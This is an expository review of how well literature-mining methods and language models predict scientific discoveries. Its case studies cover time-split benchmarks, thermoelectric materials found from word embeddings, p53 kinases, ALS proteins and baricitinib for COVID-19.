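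Papers that filled a gap received more citations than other papers and were 61% more likely to appear in multidisciplinary, high-impact journals. This suggests that filling gaps can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that an unfilled gap is promising. Researchers choose which gaps to fill, and editors may simply like unusual combinations.

The researchers also looked for features that predicted whether someone would fill a gap within five years, and found that these differed by kind of gap. This matters for time-split tests because easy gaps will probably be filled quickly and count as successes. A gap between disciplines, the kind Swanson was looking for, could easily stay open until after the test ends and count as an error.

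### Tests for language models

Researchers have since used time-split tests in other fields, including materials science, and on language models. A language model can write out a whole hypothesis, so researchers have to decide what counts as a match with a later paper. The recent tests differ in how much of the discovery they leave to the model.

In the most restricted kind, the model receives two concepts and must work out how they are related. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in 2024, all from highly ranked journals. They gave the model a database of about 10.6 million relations and 8.9 million papers from before 2024. For each pair of concepts, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, the model had to choose one of twelve types of relation (e.g. "cause" or "treat") and write an explanation.

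They built an agent, a language model that can look things up and revise its answer over several steps. The best version chose the right relation 38.42% of the time. The same model scored 43.37% when it was simply given relevant papers and answered, and 36.72% with no database. The test had only 177 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be luck, and there is little sign that searching the literature helped.

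The scores are also low for this kind of question. Only some relations make sense for a given pair. For a chemical and a disease, for example, the benchmark allows "associate", "cause" and "treat". Guessing at random among the allowed relations would give the right answer about a quarter to a third of the time for most kinds of pair.

BioDisco, a system of several cooperating agents, did much better on an easier version of the question. Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*, had it generate hypotheses about 300 pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases, and a second program judged whether each hypothesis implied a positive or a negative relation. The implied direction was correct for 90% of the chemical–gene pairs and for 82% to 83% of the others. But the researchers had removed every pair with no relation, so the system only had to get the direction right, and random guessing would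 be right about 50% of the time. In practice, a scientist also has to find out whether a relation exists.

Ke and colleagues also ran a more open test, in which they gave BioDisco the background to 134 hypotheses from biomedical papers published in August 2023. They measured how similar each of BioDisco's hypotheses was to the published one, using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

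This comparison is too weak to show that BioDisco predicted the findings. Any sensible sentence about a paper's topic should resemble its hypothesis more than a sentence about something else does. "The protein speeds up scarring" and "the protein slows down scarring" would probably get a high similarity score. A better comparison would use wrong but plausible hypotheses on the same topic.

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a paper's main idea from summaries of two earlier papers it built on. Their test set contained 7,504 papers from eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which roughly means that it got the topic right but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored about the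 same.

The researchers then trained the small model further, rewarding it when its predictions resembled the real ideas. The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Although they trained it only on papers about language processing, it also improved in the other fields. This is good evidence that a model can learn to guess how scientists combine two papers. But choosing the two papers is a large part of the work, and here another model had chosen them by reading the later paper. In closed discovery, too, someone who already knows the answer picks the topics to connect.

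### Counting support and contradiction

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of the main faults of the LitLinker test. Its system, Theorizer, reads up to 100 papers on a question about artificial intelligence and writes general laws, for example that one method improves another under certain conditions. For each law, a language model listed about five predictions and what would count as evidence for or against them. It then searched papers from July to December 2025 for experiments that tested these predictions. It checked 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers.

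Here, a later paper that contradicted a prediction counted against it, but an untested prediction did not count as wrong. Precision was the share of relevant papers that supported a prediction, averaged over the tested predictions. Recall was the share of laws for which at least one paper tested a prediction. LitLinker's precision and recall measure different quantities, so the scores are not comparable.

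When the researchers asked for accurate laws, precision was 0.90 with the papers and 0.88 when the model worked from memory alone. The papers made hardly any difference, probably because most of these laws were safe. When the researchers asked for novel laws, precision fell to 0.61 with the papers and 0.34 without. Reading therefore seems to help most when the hypothesis is unusual.

That last comparison rests on little evidence. Only 121 (16%) of the novel laws written with the papers, and 34 (4%) of those written from memory, had any relevant test in the later literature. The untested laws may be better or worse than the tested ones. Jansen and colleagues note that negative results often go unpublished, which makes contradictions harder to find and probably raises all of these scores.

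### Leakage through training data

An older program such as LitLinker used only the papers its makers gave it, so they could exclude later papers by date. Restricting a language model's searches does not remove what it learned in training, so the replication test is useless for language models. Any current model can connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease, because thousands of pages about Swanson do so.

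The usual solution is to use a model whose training text ends before the answers appeared.

| Test | Papers the system could use | Model and end of its training text | Answers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues, hypotheses | To December 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, September 2021 | August 2023 |
| Ke and colleagues, pairs | To December 2024 | GPT-4.1, June 2024 | "After 2024" |
| Yang and colleagues | To the end of 2023 | GPT-4o mini, October 2023 | 2024 |
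| He-Yueya and colleagues | Summaries of two earlier papers | Qwen3-4B, released in April 2025 | July 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jansen and colleagues | To June 2025 | GPT-4.1, June 2024 | July to December 2025 |

Jansen and colleagues left about a year between the end of the model's training text and the first answers. Ke and colleagues left nearly two years in their test on published hypotheses, for which they deliberately used an old model. The gap in their test on pairs is less clear, because they write that the relations came from literature published "after 2024". If this includes papers from 2024 itself, BioDisco could have found some of the answers in its searches, and GPT-4.1 could have learned others in training.

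He-Yueya and colleagues used papers from before July 2023 for their additional training and later ones for the test, and argue that the gains therefore reflect prediction, not memory. But the cut-off applies only to the additional training. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and its makers almost certainly trained it on text from after July 2023, which may have included some of the test papers. Gemini 3 Pro is newer still. Such overlap can't easily explain why GIANTS-4B beat the model it started from, since both had the same original training. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because some of the ideas the model seemed to predict may have come from its original training text.

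Dates don't fully protect against leaks either. A paper from January 2024 may have been online as a preprint in 2023, and its researchers may have presented the idea at a conference even earlier. If a test includes only pairs that later turned out to be related, the question itself also reveals that there is a connection to find.

To avoid leakage, researchers have to test a model on papers that appear after its training ends, which means waiting until enough have been published. All the models in the table are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores may underestimate what current models could do.

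### Models grading models

LitLinker's predictions could be checked by looking for two terms in the same record. Deciding whether two paragraphs express the same idea takes judgement, and human experts would be too slow and expensive for thousands of predictions. Researchers therefore use another language model to grade the predictions, but it may give higher grades to fluent or familiar wording than to a correct answer. Training a model on those grades may then raise its grades without making it any better at the task.

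To reduce this risk, He-Yueya and colleagues used one version of Gemini as the grader in training and another for the final test. Because two Gemini models may share preferences, the team repeated the scoring with a Qwen model. GIANTS-4B still came first, but by a smaller margin. Two doctoral students in computer science also scored 60 predictions, and their average scores had a fairly strong correlation of 0.761 with the grading model's. When the students compared GIANTS-4B with the original model on the same papers, they chose GIANTS-4B more often than the grading model did. However, two students scoring 60 predictions is a limited check on results from 7,504 test papers in eight fields.

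Agreement can be much lower on a harder judgement. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether one medical paper was irrelevant to another, inspired by it or dependent on its findings. The model and human experts chose the same label about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.429.

BioVerge checked the type of relation without a judge but used a model to score the written explanations. The average explanation score was between about 53 and 58 out of 100 for every version of the system, even though the share of correct relations ranged from 17.5% to 43%. The explanation score is therefore a poor indicator of whether the relation is correct.

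The agent's scores for its own hypotheses were no better as a guide. Yang and colleagues let it stop once a hypothesis reached a set score. When they raised that score from 50 to 90 out of 100, the share of correct relations fell from 38% to 31%.

Jansen and colleagues had one company's model write the laws and another company's model grade them. The grader also had to apply written criteria to each experiment, which makes the grades less subjective than answers to a general question about quality. The researchers also asked the model that wrote the laws how likely they were to be true. Its estimates of 79% to 83% for the accurate laws were close to the results, but its estimates for the novel ones were too high. It gave the novel laws written from memory a 67% chance on average, while the later papers supported only 34% of their tested predictions.

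Ke and colleagues had a model compare versions of BioDisco, and the full system ranked highest for novelty and significance. They also asked nine specialists in immunology and heart disease to rate some of the hypotheses. The specialists found the revised hypotheses more novel than the first drafts, but not necessarily easier to verify. Ke and colleagues warn that both kinds of rating only measure whether a hypothesis seems novel or important. They also object to time-split tests in general, because a hypothesis can be useful even if it later turns out to be false.

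## Thermoelectric materials found from word patterns

Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity, so they could recover some of the energy that engines and factories lose as heat. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a model on materials science abstracts and used it to pick out compounds that none of those abstracts had connected with thermoelectricity. The model was good at predicting which compounds researchers would later study. There is much less evidence that its top-ranked compounds are good thermoelectrics.

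### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Tshitoyan and colleagues made theirs with Word2vec, a small neural network trained to predict the words near a given word, in this case up to eight words away. To predict well, the network has to give similar numbers to words with similar neighbours. After training, the researchers ignored the predictions and kept the 200 numbers for each word.

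The researchers collected about 3.3 million abstracts and trained the network on the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials. They programmed no chemistry into it, and it processed a formula such as LiCoO2 like any other word. Yet the five compounds closest to LiCoO2, a common cathode material in lithium-ion batteries, were all lithium-ion cathode materials too. Embeddings can also be added and subtracted. Subtracting "NiFe" from "ferromagnetic" and adding "IrMn" gives a vector close to that of "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn. The model solved about half of the analogies like this that the researchers tried.

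To compare two words, they treated each list as an arrow, or vector, and took the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since "thermoelectric" and "Bi2Te3" are both words, the same formula can compare a property with a compound. The researchers ranked compounds by their similarity to "thermoelectric" and removed any that appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one, such as "Seebeck". Their predictions were the highest-ranked compounds that remained.

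Tshitoyan and colleagues interpret the score as the likelihood that a compound will appear in an abstract with the word "thermoelectric". The score therefore predicts what people will write, and describes the compound only indirectly.

### From CsAgGa2Se4 to "thermoelectric"

The third compound on the list was CsAgGa2Se4. The words that linked it most strongly to "thermoelectric" included "chalcogenide", "band gap", "optoelectronic" and "photovoltaic applications". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, which are compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium. Most thermoelectrics also have a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. Researchers often study the same materials for solar cells, other optical devices and thermoelectrics.

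This looks like an ABC link, with CsAgGa2Se4 as A, "chalcogenide" as B and "thermoelectric" as C. But the links here are mostly resemblances, while Swanson's links between fish oil and Raynaud's disease were claimed effects, such as fish oil making blood less viscous. CsAgGa2Se4 belongs to a family with many thermoelectric members, so it may be thermoelectric too. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the four words is about how well the compound conducts heat, which matters a great deal in a thermoelectric.

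The embedding also combines many weak links, so a single misleading term has less effect on a prediction. But the prediction is harder to check, because a list of influential words explains much less than the papers Swanson could read behind each of his links.

*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review, points out another limitation, which is that Word2vec gives each word a single vector, whatever the context. It therefore has trouble with negation, and an abstract that describes a compound as a poor thermoelectric may still move the compound's vector closer to that of "thermoelectric". Tshitoyan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect it to be small, because abstracts tend to emphasise positive results.

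### Computed and measured properties

Engineers rate a thermoelectric by its figure of merit,

zT = S²σT/κ,

where S is the voltage the material produces per degree of temperature difference, σ is its electrical conductivity, T is the temperature and κ is its thermal conductivity. A good thermoelectric conducts electricity well and heat badly, which is an unusual combination. Commercial materials have a zT of around 1. The product S²σ is the power factor.

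Tshitoyan and colleagues first compared their ranking with power factors computed by density functional theory, a standard way of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. They had these values for 7,663 candidates and 1,820 known thermoelectrics. The top ten candidates had an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for the known thermoelectrics.

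This is encouraging, but ten compounds is a small sample, and the power factor doesn't account for heat conduction. The computed values are also unreliable, since their rank correlation with measured power factors was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The model's ranking did better, with correlations of 0.59 with measured power factors and 0.52 with measured zT across 83 materials. But the measurements came from a dataset published in 2013, and the model was trained on abstracts up to 2018, some of which probably described the same materials as good thermoelectrics. The comparison therefore shows that the embeddings contain information about thermoelectric quality, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict the quality of an unstudied compound.

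### Predictions from each year's abstracts

For a time-split test, the researchers trained 18 more models, each on abstracts published before a different cutoff year from 2001 to 2018. They took the top 50 predictions from each and counted how many later appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword.

On average, the predicted compounds were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as a randomly chosen unstudied compound, and three times as likely as a random compound with a computed band gap. The second baseline is fairer, because a specialist would rule out most metals anyway. Neither baseline accounts for how popular a compound is with researchers, which may explain some of the advantage. The method gave similar results for photovoltaics, ferroelectrics and topological insulators.

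The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe2, which another group reported as a thermoelectric in 2012. It is now one of the best thermoelectrics known, with a zT of about 1.4. Researchers suggested two of the others, ReS2 and CdIn2Te4, eight or nine years after the model would first have listed them. Nobody had studied the remaining two, HgZnTe and SmInO3, when Tshitoyan and colleagues wrote. HgZnTe contains mercury, which is toxic, and SmInO3 contains samarium and indium, which are expensive.

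ReS2 rose sharply in the ranking in 2015, shortly after researchers reported a record zT for SnSe, which is also a layered material. The rise may reflect a sound analogy between the two, but a new fashion for studying layered materials would also produce it.

The researchers then searched by hand for earlier work on the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts, and found that 48 (32%) had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers missing from their collection. Like the predictions for curcumin, these were not new, but they still count in the model's favour as forecasts because its training data did not include those papers.

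### What happened to the top candidates

Nobody seems to have made Li2CuSb, the first material on the 2019 list, and measured its thermoelectric performance. In *First-principles lattice thermal conductivity calculation for Li2CuSb*, Togo calculated how well its crystal lattice conducts heat. Shukla, Pandey and Pandey (2022) calculated in *First-principle calculations on Li2CuSb* that it is a metal, which would normally make it a poor thermoelectric, and proposed using it in battery anodes.

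Two groups have made and measured Li3Sb, one of the ten candidates with the high average power factor. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Thermoelectric performance of binary lithium-based compounds*, reported a zT of 0.3 and called it low. Yahyaoglu, Soldi and colleagues (2021), in *Stress/pressure-stabilized cubic polymorph of Li3Sb with improved thermoelectric performance*, made a different crystal form by grinding lithium and antimony in a ball mill. Its zT reached 0.4 at 625 K, although earlier calculations had predicted 2.4 or more at 900 K under favourable assumptions. The material decomposed badly within 15 minutes in air.

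Yahyaoglu and colleagues were following up those calculations, which other researchers had published while Tshitoyan and colleagues were still preparing their paper. The text model had picked out a compound that physicists were also finding through calculations, and the compound turned out to be a working thermoelectric with modest performance.

CuGaTe2 is a much better material, but researchers found it without the model. *Data analytics accelerates the experimental discovery of Cu1−xAgxGaTe2 based thermoelectric chalcogenides* (2023) describes a related alloy with a measured zT of about 1.9. The team found the alloy by training a program on experimental measurements, so the discovery did not come from reading alone.

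### Adding the scientists

Tshitoyan's model uses the words in abstracts but not the authors' names. Sourati and Evans (2023) added this information in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, reasoning that scientists are more likely to connect a material with a property if they, or people they work with, already know both.

1. They built a network in which each paper joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions.
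2. Starting from a property such as thermoelectricity, a program picked a random paper that mentioned it, moved to a random author or material from that paper, picked another paper containing that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps.
3. After 250,000 such walks, they deleted the authors' names and trained Word2vec on what was left, as if each walk were a sentence.
4. They ranked materials by similarity to the property, as before.

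Using papers from before 2001, they predicted thermoelectric, ferroelectric and photovoltaic materials and checked the top 50 of each kind against papers up to 2018. On average, their predictions were right about twice as often as the text-only model's.

They also ranked existing drugs for COVID-19, using papers from before 2020. By July 2021, 42% of their top 50 were in registered trials, compared with 12% for the text-only model and about 7% of all the drugs considered. The paper describes the improvement as 350 to 400%, but 42% is 3.5 times 12%, an increase of 250%.

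Author information doesn't account for all of the improvement, because a version that ignored authors still beat the text-only model, perhaps because it also left out most of the distracting words. In a separate test with another kind of neural network, including authors raised precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectrics, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectrics and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaics.

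Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) reran the thermoelectric test in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*. With 250,000 usable walks, 76% of the top 50 candidates were correct when the walks gave authors and materials equal weight, and 53% were correct when the walks avoided authors. Both versions did far better than chance, since 6.6% of all the candidates were correct.

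But the results varied a lot with the number of walks. Without authors, precision peaked at about 64% and then fell below 20% as the researchers added more walks, and nobody making a forecast in 2001 could have known where to stop. Choosing the setting that best recovers known thermoelectrics would not have helped, because recovery stayed close to perfect while the forecasts got worse. This is direct evidence that the usual test in literature-based discovery, rediscovering old answers, is a poor guide to how well a method finds new ones. Wu and colleagues instead stop when the compounds closest to the word "thermoelectric" largely match those closest to known thermoelectrics. On average, this came within two percentage points of the best possible result for the top 250, but it worked less well for the top 50.

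The test also leaves out most of the later discoveries. Of the 3,720 materials that became associated with thermoelectricity between 2001 and 2018, only 828 were among the candidates, mostly because the others did not appear in the earlier papers, so even a perfect ranking could have found only 22% of them. *Predicting the future applications of any stoichiometric inorganic material* (2024) addresses this by building a vector for an unseen compound from the characters in its formula.

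### Predicting nature and predicting researchers

Anubhav Jain, who co-led the 2019 study, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The time-split test instead measures whether people later studied them.

Sourati and Evans used the same network to predict who would make the discoveries, and 40% of the 50 authors they ranked highest published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year. Whether two chemists have worked together does not affect how a crystal conducts heat, so if knowing about their collaboration improves the forecast, the forecast must partly be predicting what chemists will do. Experts tend to study promising materials, so their interest is also some evidence about the materials, but the test does not separate the materials' promise from the chemists' behavior.

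Suppose 100 popular compounds each have a 50% chance of being studied in the next five years, and 10 of them are good thermoelectrics. Another 100 obscure compounds each have a 2% chance, and 40 of them are good. If a list is scored by how many of its compounds are studied in later papers, the popular list would score about 50 and the obscure list about 2, even though the obscure list contains four times as many good materials.

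The COVID-19 test has a similar weakness, because a prediction counts as correct once someone registers a trial of the drug. Predicting hydroxychloroquine would count as correct, although the drug did not help hospitalized patients in large trials.

Sourati and Evans also reversed their method to look for ideas that scientists would miss. They scored each material's plausibility by its similarity to the property in the text-only model, and its remoteness by the number of steps between the two in the network of papers and authors. A setting, β, ranges from −1 to 1 and controls how the two scores are weighted. Negative values favour materials familiar to the property's researchers, zero uses plausibility alone, and positive values favour remote materials. At −1 and 1, plausibility has no effect.

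As β rose, fewer of the predictions appeared in later papers, and those that did usually took longer. But the predictions' average quality, estimated from physical calculations or protein networks, did not drop until β reached about 0.4. The best balance was usually at a β between 0.2 and 0.3. For thermoelectrics, estimated quality was even higher for remote materials than for familiar ones, which Sourati and Evans take as a sign that scientists crowd into areas with little left to find.

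That may be right, but the evidence for what they call "alien" hypotheses is only computational. For thermoelectrics, they used the computed power factor, which agreed poorly with measurements in the 2019 study. Scientists may also avoid a material for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as toxicity, cost or decomposition in air. Kostoff made a similar point about insulin for Huntington's disease. To find out whether the remote predictions are better, a laboratory would have to make and measure a batch of them and a batch of familiar ones.

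### Language models in materials science

More recent work often replaces Word2vec with language models, which can represent a word differently in different contexts. *From Word2Vec to Transformers* (2026) compares the two approaches for screening possible catalysts by their similarity to the words "conductivity" and "dielectric". *Large Language Model Assisted Discovery of Optimal Dopants for Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance* (2026) uses the language model BERT to turn the compositions of thermoelectrics into numbers, from which a second network predicts their performance. The researchers used this method to choose elements to add to the thermoelectric CoSb3 and checked the choices by simulation.

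In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) tried more openly to predict research topics. They had a language model extract concepts from 221,000 abstracts and trained other models to predict which pairs would first appear together between 2020 and 2022. Of the 2 million pairs in a test set, 307 did. Of these, 290 already shared at least one linking concept, so the ABC model could have proposed nearly all of them. The best model flagged about 165,000 pairs, including 253 of the 307. About one flagged pair in 650 was therefore correct, which is ten times better than chance, but 165,000 pairs are far too many for anyone to read.

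The researchers also gave ten materials scientists suggestions based on their own recent papers. Of the 292 suggestions the scientists classified, they found 77 (26%) interesting and 99 nonsensical or impossible to understand. Another 71 were already in print, and 36 were trivial. The scientists liked 24 of the 53 suggestions that a language model had picked out as promising and explained in a short paragraph. Several scientists first dismissed a suggestion as nonsense, then changed their minds after reading the explanation, which may have shown them a real possibility or only made a weak idea sound better. Marwitz and colleagues report promising but unpublished battery tests of a material similar to one of the suggestions, which was to combine ceramics with graphene oxide.

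## Protein rankings and baricitinib taken to the laboratory and the clinic

Researchers have mostly checked the thermoelectric rankings against later papers, which partly reflect what scientists find interesting. A more direct check is to test candidates from the top and bottom of a ranking in the laboratory and see whether the top ones do better. Two groups did this with proteins that IBM software had ranked.

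Another proposal reached large trials in patients. In February 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London drug company, suggested treating COVID-19 with the arthritis drug baricitinib, which turned out to save lives. But the trials give little support to the most original part of their reasoning, and much of the proposal came from databases and human judgement rather than the text of papers.

### A ranking of kinases

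The protein p53 stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die, and cancers carry mutations in its gene more often than in any other gene. Kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, help control p53. Humans have more than 500 kinases, and knowing which ones act on p53 could suggest new drug targets.

IBM and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston built a system called KnIT to suggest them. Spangler, Wilkins and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Automated hypothesis generation based on mining scientific literature*. Choi, Dayaram and colleagues (2018) took a later version to the laboratory in *Literature-based automated discovery of tumor suppressor p53 phosphorylation and inhibition by NEK2*. It worked like this:

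1. Search 21 million abstracts for the names of human kinases, and keep the 259 kinases with at least ten abstracts each.
2. Turn the words in each kinase's abstracts into a list of numbers, and compare the lists by their cosine, as in the thermoelectric study.
3. Connect the kinases whose lists are similar enough, to form a network.
4. Mark the kinases already known to phosphorylate p53 (attach a phosphate to it), and let the marks spread through the network.
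5. Rank the unmarked kinases by how much of the mark reaches them.

A common way to do step 4 is to repeat the update

f ← αSf + (1 − α)y

until the scores stop changing. Here f is the list of scores, y is 1 for each marked kinase and 0 for the others, S contains the strengths of the connections, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the marks spread. A kinase scores highly if it is close to several marked ones, even if it has no direct connection to any of them.

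This task is narrower than Swanson's. The researchers had already decided that every hypothesis would have the form "kinase X phosphorylates p53", and the program only had to rank the kinases. Finding one more kinase that acts on p53 would not be very surprising, since almost a third of the abstracts on p53 mention kinases. But a fixed list is much easier to test. Researchers can use the same experiment for every candidate and find out whether the ranking is any good, which would be very hard with proposals as varied as magnesium for migraine and arginine for somatomedin C.

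Spangler and colleagues first tried KnIT on papers published up to 2003. The test covered 74 kinases, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows promise in automated reasoning, hypothesis generation over complete medical literature* (2014). Scientists already knew that ten of them phosphorylate p53, and over the following decade they found that nine more do. KnIT predicted seven of those nine.

How good this result is depends on how many of the 64 unmarked kinases counted as predictions. If KnIT had picked the top half of the list, a random order would have put at least seven of the nine there about 7% of the time. If it had picked only the top quarter, the chance would be about one in 2,000. By 2014 scientists knew of 33 kinases that act on p53 and had discovered about half of them after 2003, so the list of 74 left out around seven of the later discoveries.

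### Six kinases that passed two tests

Choi and colleagues ranked the kinases again, using abstracts up to January 2014, and chose 26 commercially available ones from the top and bottom of the list. When they mixed each kinase with p53 in a test tube, nine phosphorylated it strongly. In human cells, 12 of the 26 bound to p53. Six kinases passed both tests, and they ranked higher than would be likely by chance (p = 0.005).

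The result is informative because the researchers also tested low-ranked kinases. If they had tested only the top of the list, six successes could have meant that many kinases pass these two tests. Comparing the extremes doesn't show how well the program orders the kinases in between, but it is still a better test than any that Swanson's hypotheses received.

Choi and colleagues did not consider the two tests conclusive, so they studied one of the six, NEK2, in detail. They found that it attaches a phosphate to p53 at one site, and that p53 then becomes less stable and less active. In one experiment, about 14% of cells given p53 alone were dying, compared with 2% of cells given both p53 and NEK2. A disabled form of NEK2 lacked these effects, and reducing the cells' own NEK2 made p53 more active. The researchers needed these cell experiments to learn whether NEK2 switches p53 on or off, because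 the ranking contained no information about that.

NEK2 was also a fairly natural guess. Like Aurora kinase A, it helps cells divide, and biologists already knew that Aurora kinase A phosphorylates p53 at the same site and destabilises it.

At least one of the other five, PLK1, was not new. In 2004 Kiyohiro Ando and colleagues published *Polo-like kinase 1 (Plk1) inhibits p53 function by physical interaction and phosphorylation*, but KnIT's list of known p53 kinases evidently left PLK1 out. The paper's abstract was presumably among the 21 million that the program searched, so the words "p53" and "phosphorylation" may even have raised PLK1's ranking. Kostoff found the same problem with curcumin, but here the earlier paper may have been in the system's own collection.

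The method did only moderately well in time-split tests on three other proteins. It ranked a later discovery above a randomly chosen other kinase between 65% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Proteins altered in ALS

In *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (2017), Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues used similar IBM software, called Watson, to study amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills within two to five years of diagnosis. Researchers had linked ALS to mutations in the genes for 11 RNA-binding proteins, which help cells process and transport RNA. Bakkar and colleagues took the other 1,467 RNA-binding proteins that had appeared in at least one abstract by the end of 2015 and had Watson rank them by how similar their abstracts were to those on the 11.

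They checked the method in two ways beforehand. First, they removed each of the 11 proteins from the known set in turn and looked at where Watson ranked it. Ten ranked in the top 8%, and the other, angiogenin, ranked 713th. This was an easy test, because by 2015 many abstracts on a protein such as TDP-43 were about ALS, and shared mentions of the disease would have been enough to make the proteins look similar.

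The second check, a time-split test on abstracts from before 2013, was fairer. Watson ranked about 1,400 proteins, including four that researchers linked over the next few years to ALS through mutations. These came 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th, far better than chance, though a laboratory would have had to test 165 candidates to find all four.

The researchers then examined the top ten proteins in the full ranking, using spinal cord and cerebellum tissue from people who had died with and without ALS, and nerve cells grown from patients' stem cells. They counted a protein as altered if at least two methods showed a significant difference in its location, its quantity or the quantity of its RNA.

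Bakkar and colleagues report that eight of the top ten proteins were altered. But three of the eight already had a published link to ALS, and the researchers did not retest two of those. A fairer score counts only the seven proteins with no earlier link, of which five were altered.

For comparison, they tested three proteins from the very bottom of the list, chosen because antibodies for them were commercially available, and found no changes in any of them. Three proteins are too few for a reliable comparison, because even if the ranking had no value, a result at least as uneven as five of seven against none of three would occur about one time in six, by Fisher's exact test. All three also work with transfer RNA, while most of the known ALS proteins work with messenger RNA. The comparison may only show that proteins that work with messenger RNA change more in ALS than those that work with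 transfer RNA, which a specialist could have guessed.

Bakkar and colleagues put the probability of getting eight of ten by chance much lower, at 7 in 100,000. They assumed that 20% of all RNA-binding proteins are altered in ALS and called this conservative, but the true share is unknown and could be a good deal higher under their criteria. They took up to eight kinds of measurement on each protein and accepted changes in either direction. One protein, SYNCRIP, counted as altered with more protein but less RNA in the same part of the brain. If half of all RNA-binding proteins would pass such a test, five or more out of seven would pass by chance about 23% of the time. Testing twenty proteins chosen at random from the list would have shown how common such changes are.

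Finding altered proteins in a dead patient's tissue also doesn't establish that they cause ALS, because the disease kills nerve cells and a dying cell probably has many abnormal proteins. The researchers searched public data for ALS mutations in the genes for the ten top-ranked proteins and found none.

The software apparently confused one failed candidate, hnRNPH2, with a similarly named protein that other researchers had linked to ALS. It also ranked DDX58 only 769th, although another group reported in 2016 that the protein is altered in ALS. DDX58 is best known for detecting viruses, so papers describe it in quite different words from those used for known ALS proteins. Ranking proteins by their resemblance to known ones tends to miss any that contribute to a disease in a new way.

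Four of the eight proteins that Bakkar and colleagues tested were already listed in the supplementary tables of earlier studies as possible partners of known ALS proteins. Watson had only the abstracts, so it did not find them in those tables. Such tables list hundreds of proteins with little to show which ones matter, and the best use for a ranking like Watson's may be to choose among them.

### How BenevolentAI chose baricitinib

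BenevolentAI's scientists worked with a knowledge graph, a network that joins drugs, proteins and diseases by relationships such as "inhibits". They had built it from dozens of databases and from papers that software had read. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) describe the search in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*. In January 2020 the graph contained very little about the new virus, so they first added about 40,000 relationships from recent papers on coronaviruses. They then took these steps:

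1. They asked the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the infection, and mapped the interactions among the 556 it returned.
2. They searched papers for proteins that often appear in the same paragraph as terms for viral entry, and kept those that were also in the network. One small cluster included AAK1, an enzyme that helps to control endocytosis, in which a cell takes in material by folding its membrane around it. Many viruses enter cells this way.
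3. They added more proteins connected with endocytosis, and others connected with inflammation, because an excessive immune response damages the lungs of the sickest patients.
4. They asked for approved drugs that act on both groups of proteins, and got 16.
5. They removed the drugs that would not reach a high enough concentration in the body to block both.

This left baricitinib, a drug that treats rheumatoid arthritis by blocking the Janus kinases (JAKs), which pass on inflammatory signals inside cells. It also binds strongly to AAK1. Smith and colleagues say the search took 48 hours.

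The early letters suggest that the antiviral idea came first. In *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*, published in the *Lancet* in early February, Richardson and his colleagues (2020) looked mainly for drugs that might block infection. Their graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, including 47 approved drugs, and six of those bound strongly to AAK1. Several were cancer drugs with serious side effects. On 27 February, Stebbing, Phelan and colleagues (2020) reported in *COVID-19* that they had searched the approved drugs again for any that might reduce both infection and inflammation. They thought that two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, might reduce inflammation but would not block infection at doses patients could tolerate.

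Each of the two proposed effects is an ABC link. Baricitinib blocks AAK1, and AAK1 helps viruses enter cells. Baricitinib also blocks JAKs, and JAKs pass on the inflammatory signals that are high in severe COVID-19. The individual connections were already in print. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* credits 2016 work by Sorrell and colleagues with the discovery that baricitinib binds AAK1. The conclusion was almost bound to be new, because the disease was only weeks old.

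### Databases and human judgement

Nearly 20% of the relationships in BenevolentAI's graph came from the literature alone. The deciding evidence in step 5 was laboratory and clinical measurements of how tightly each drug binds each protein and how much of the drug circulates in the blood. The scientists made the proposal without new experiments, so it counts as reading in a broad sense, but they read tables as much as papers.

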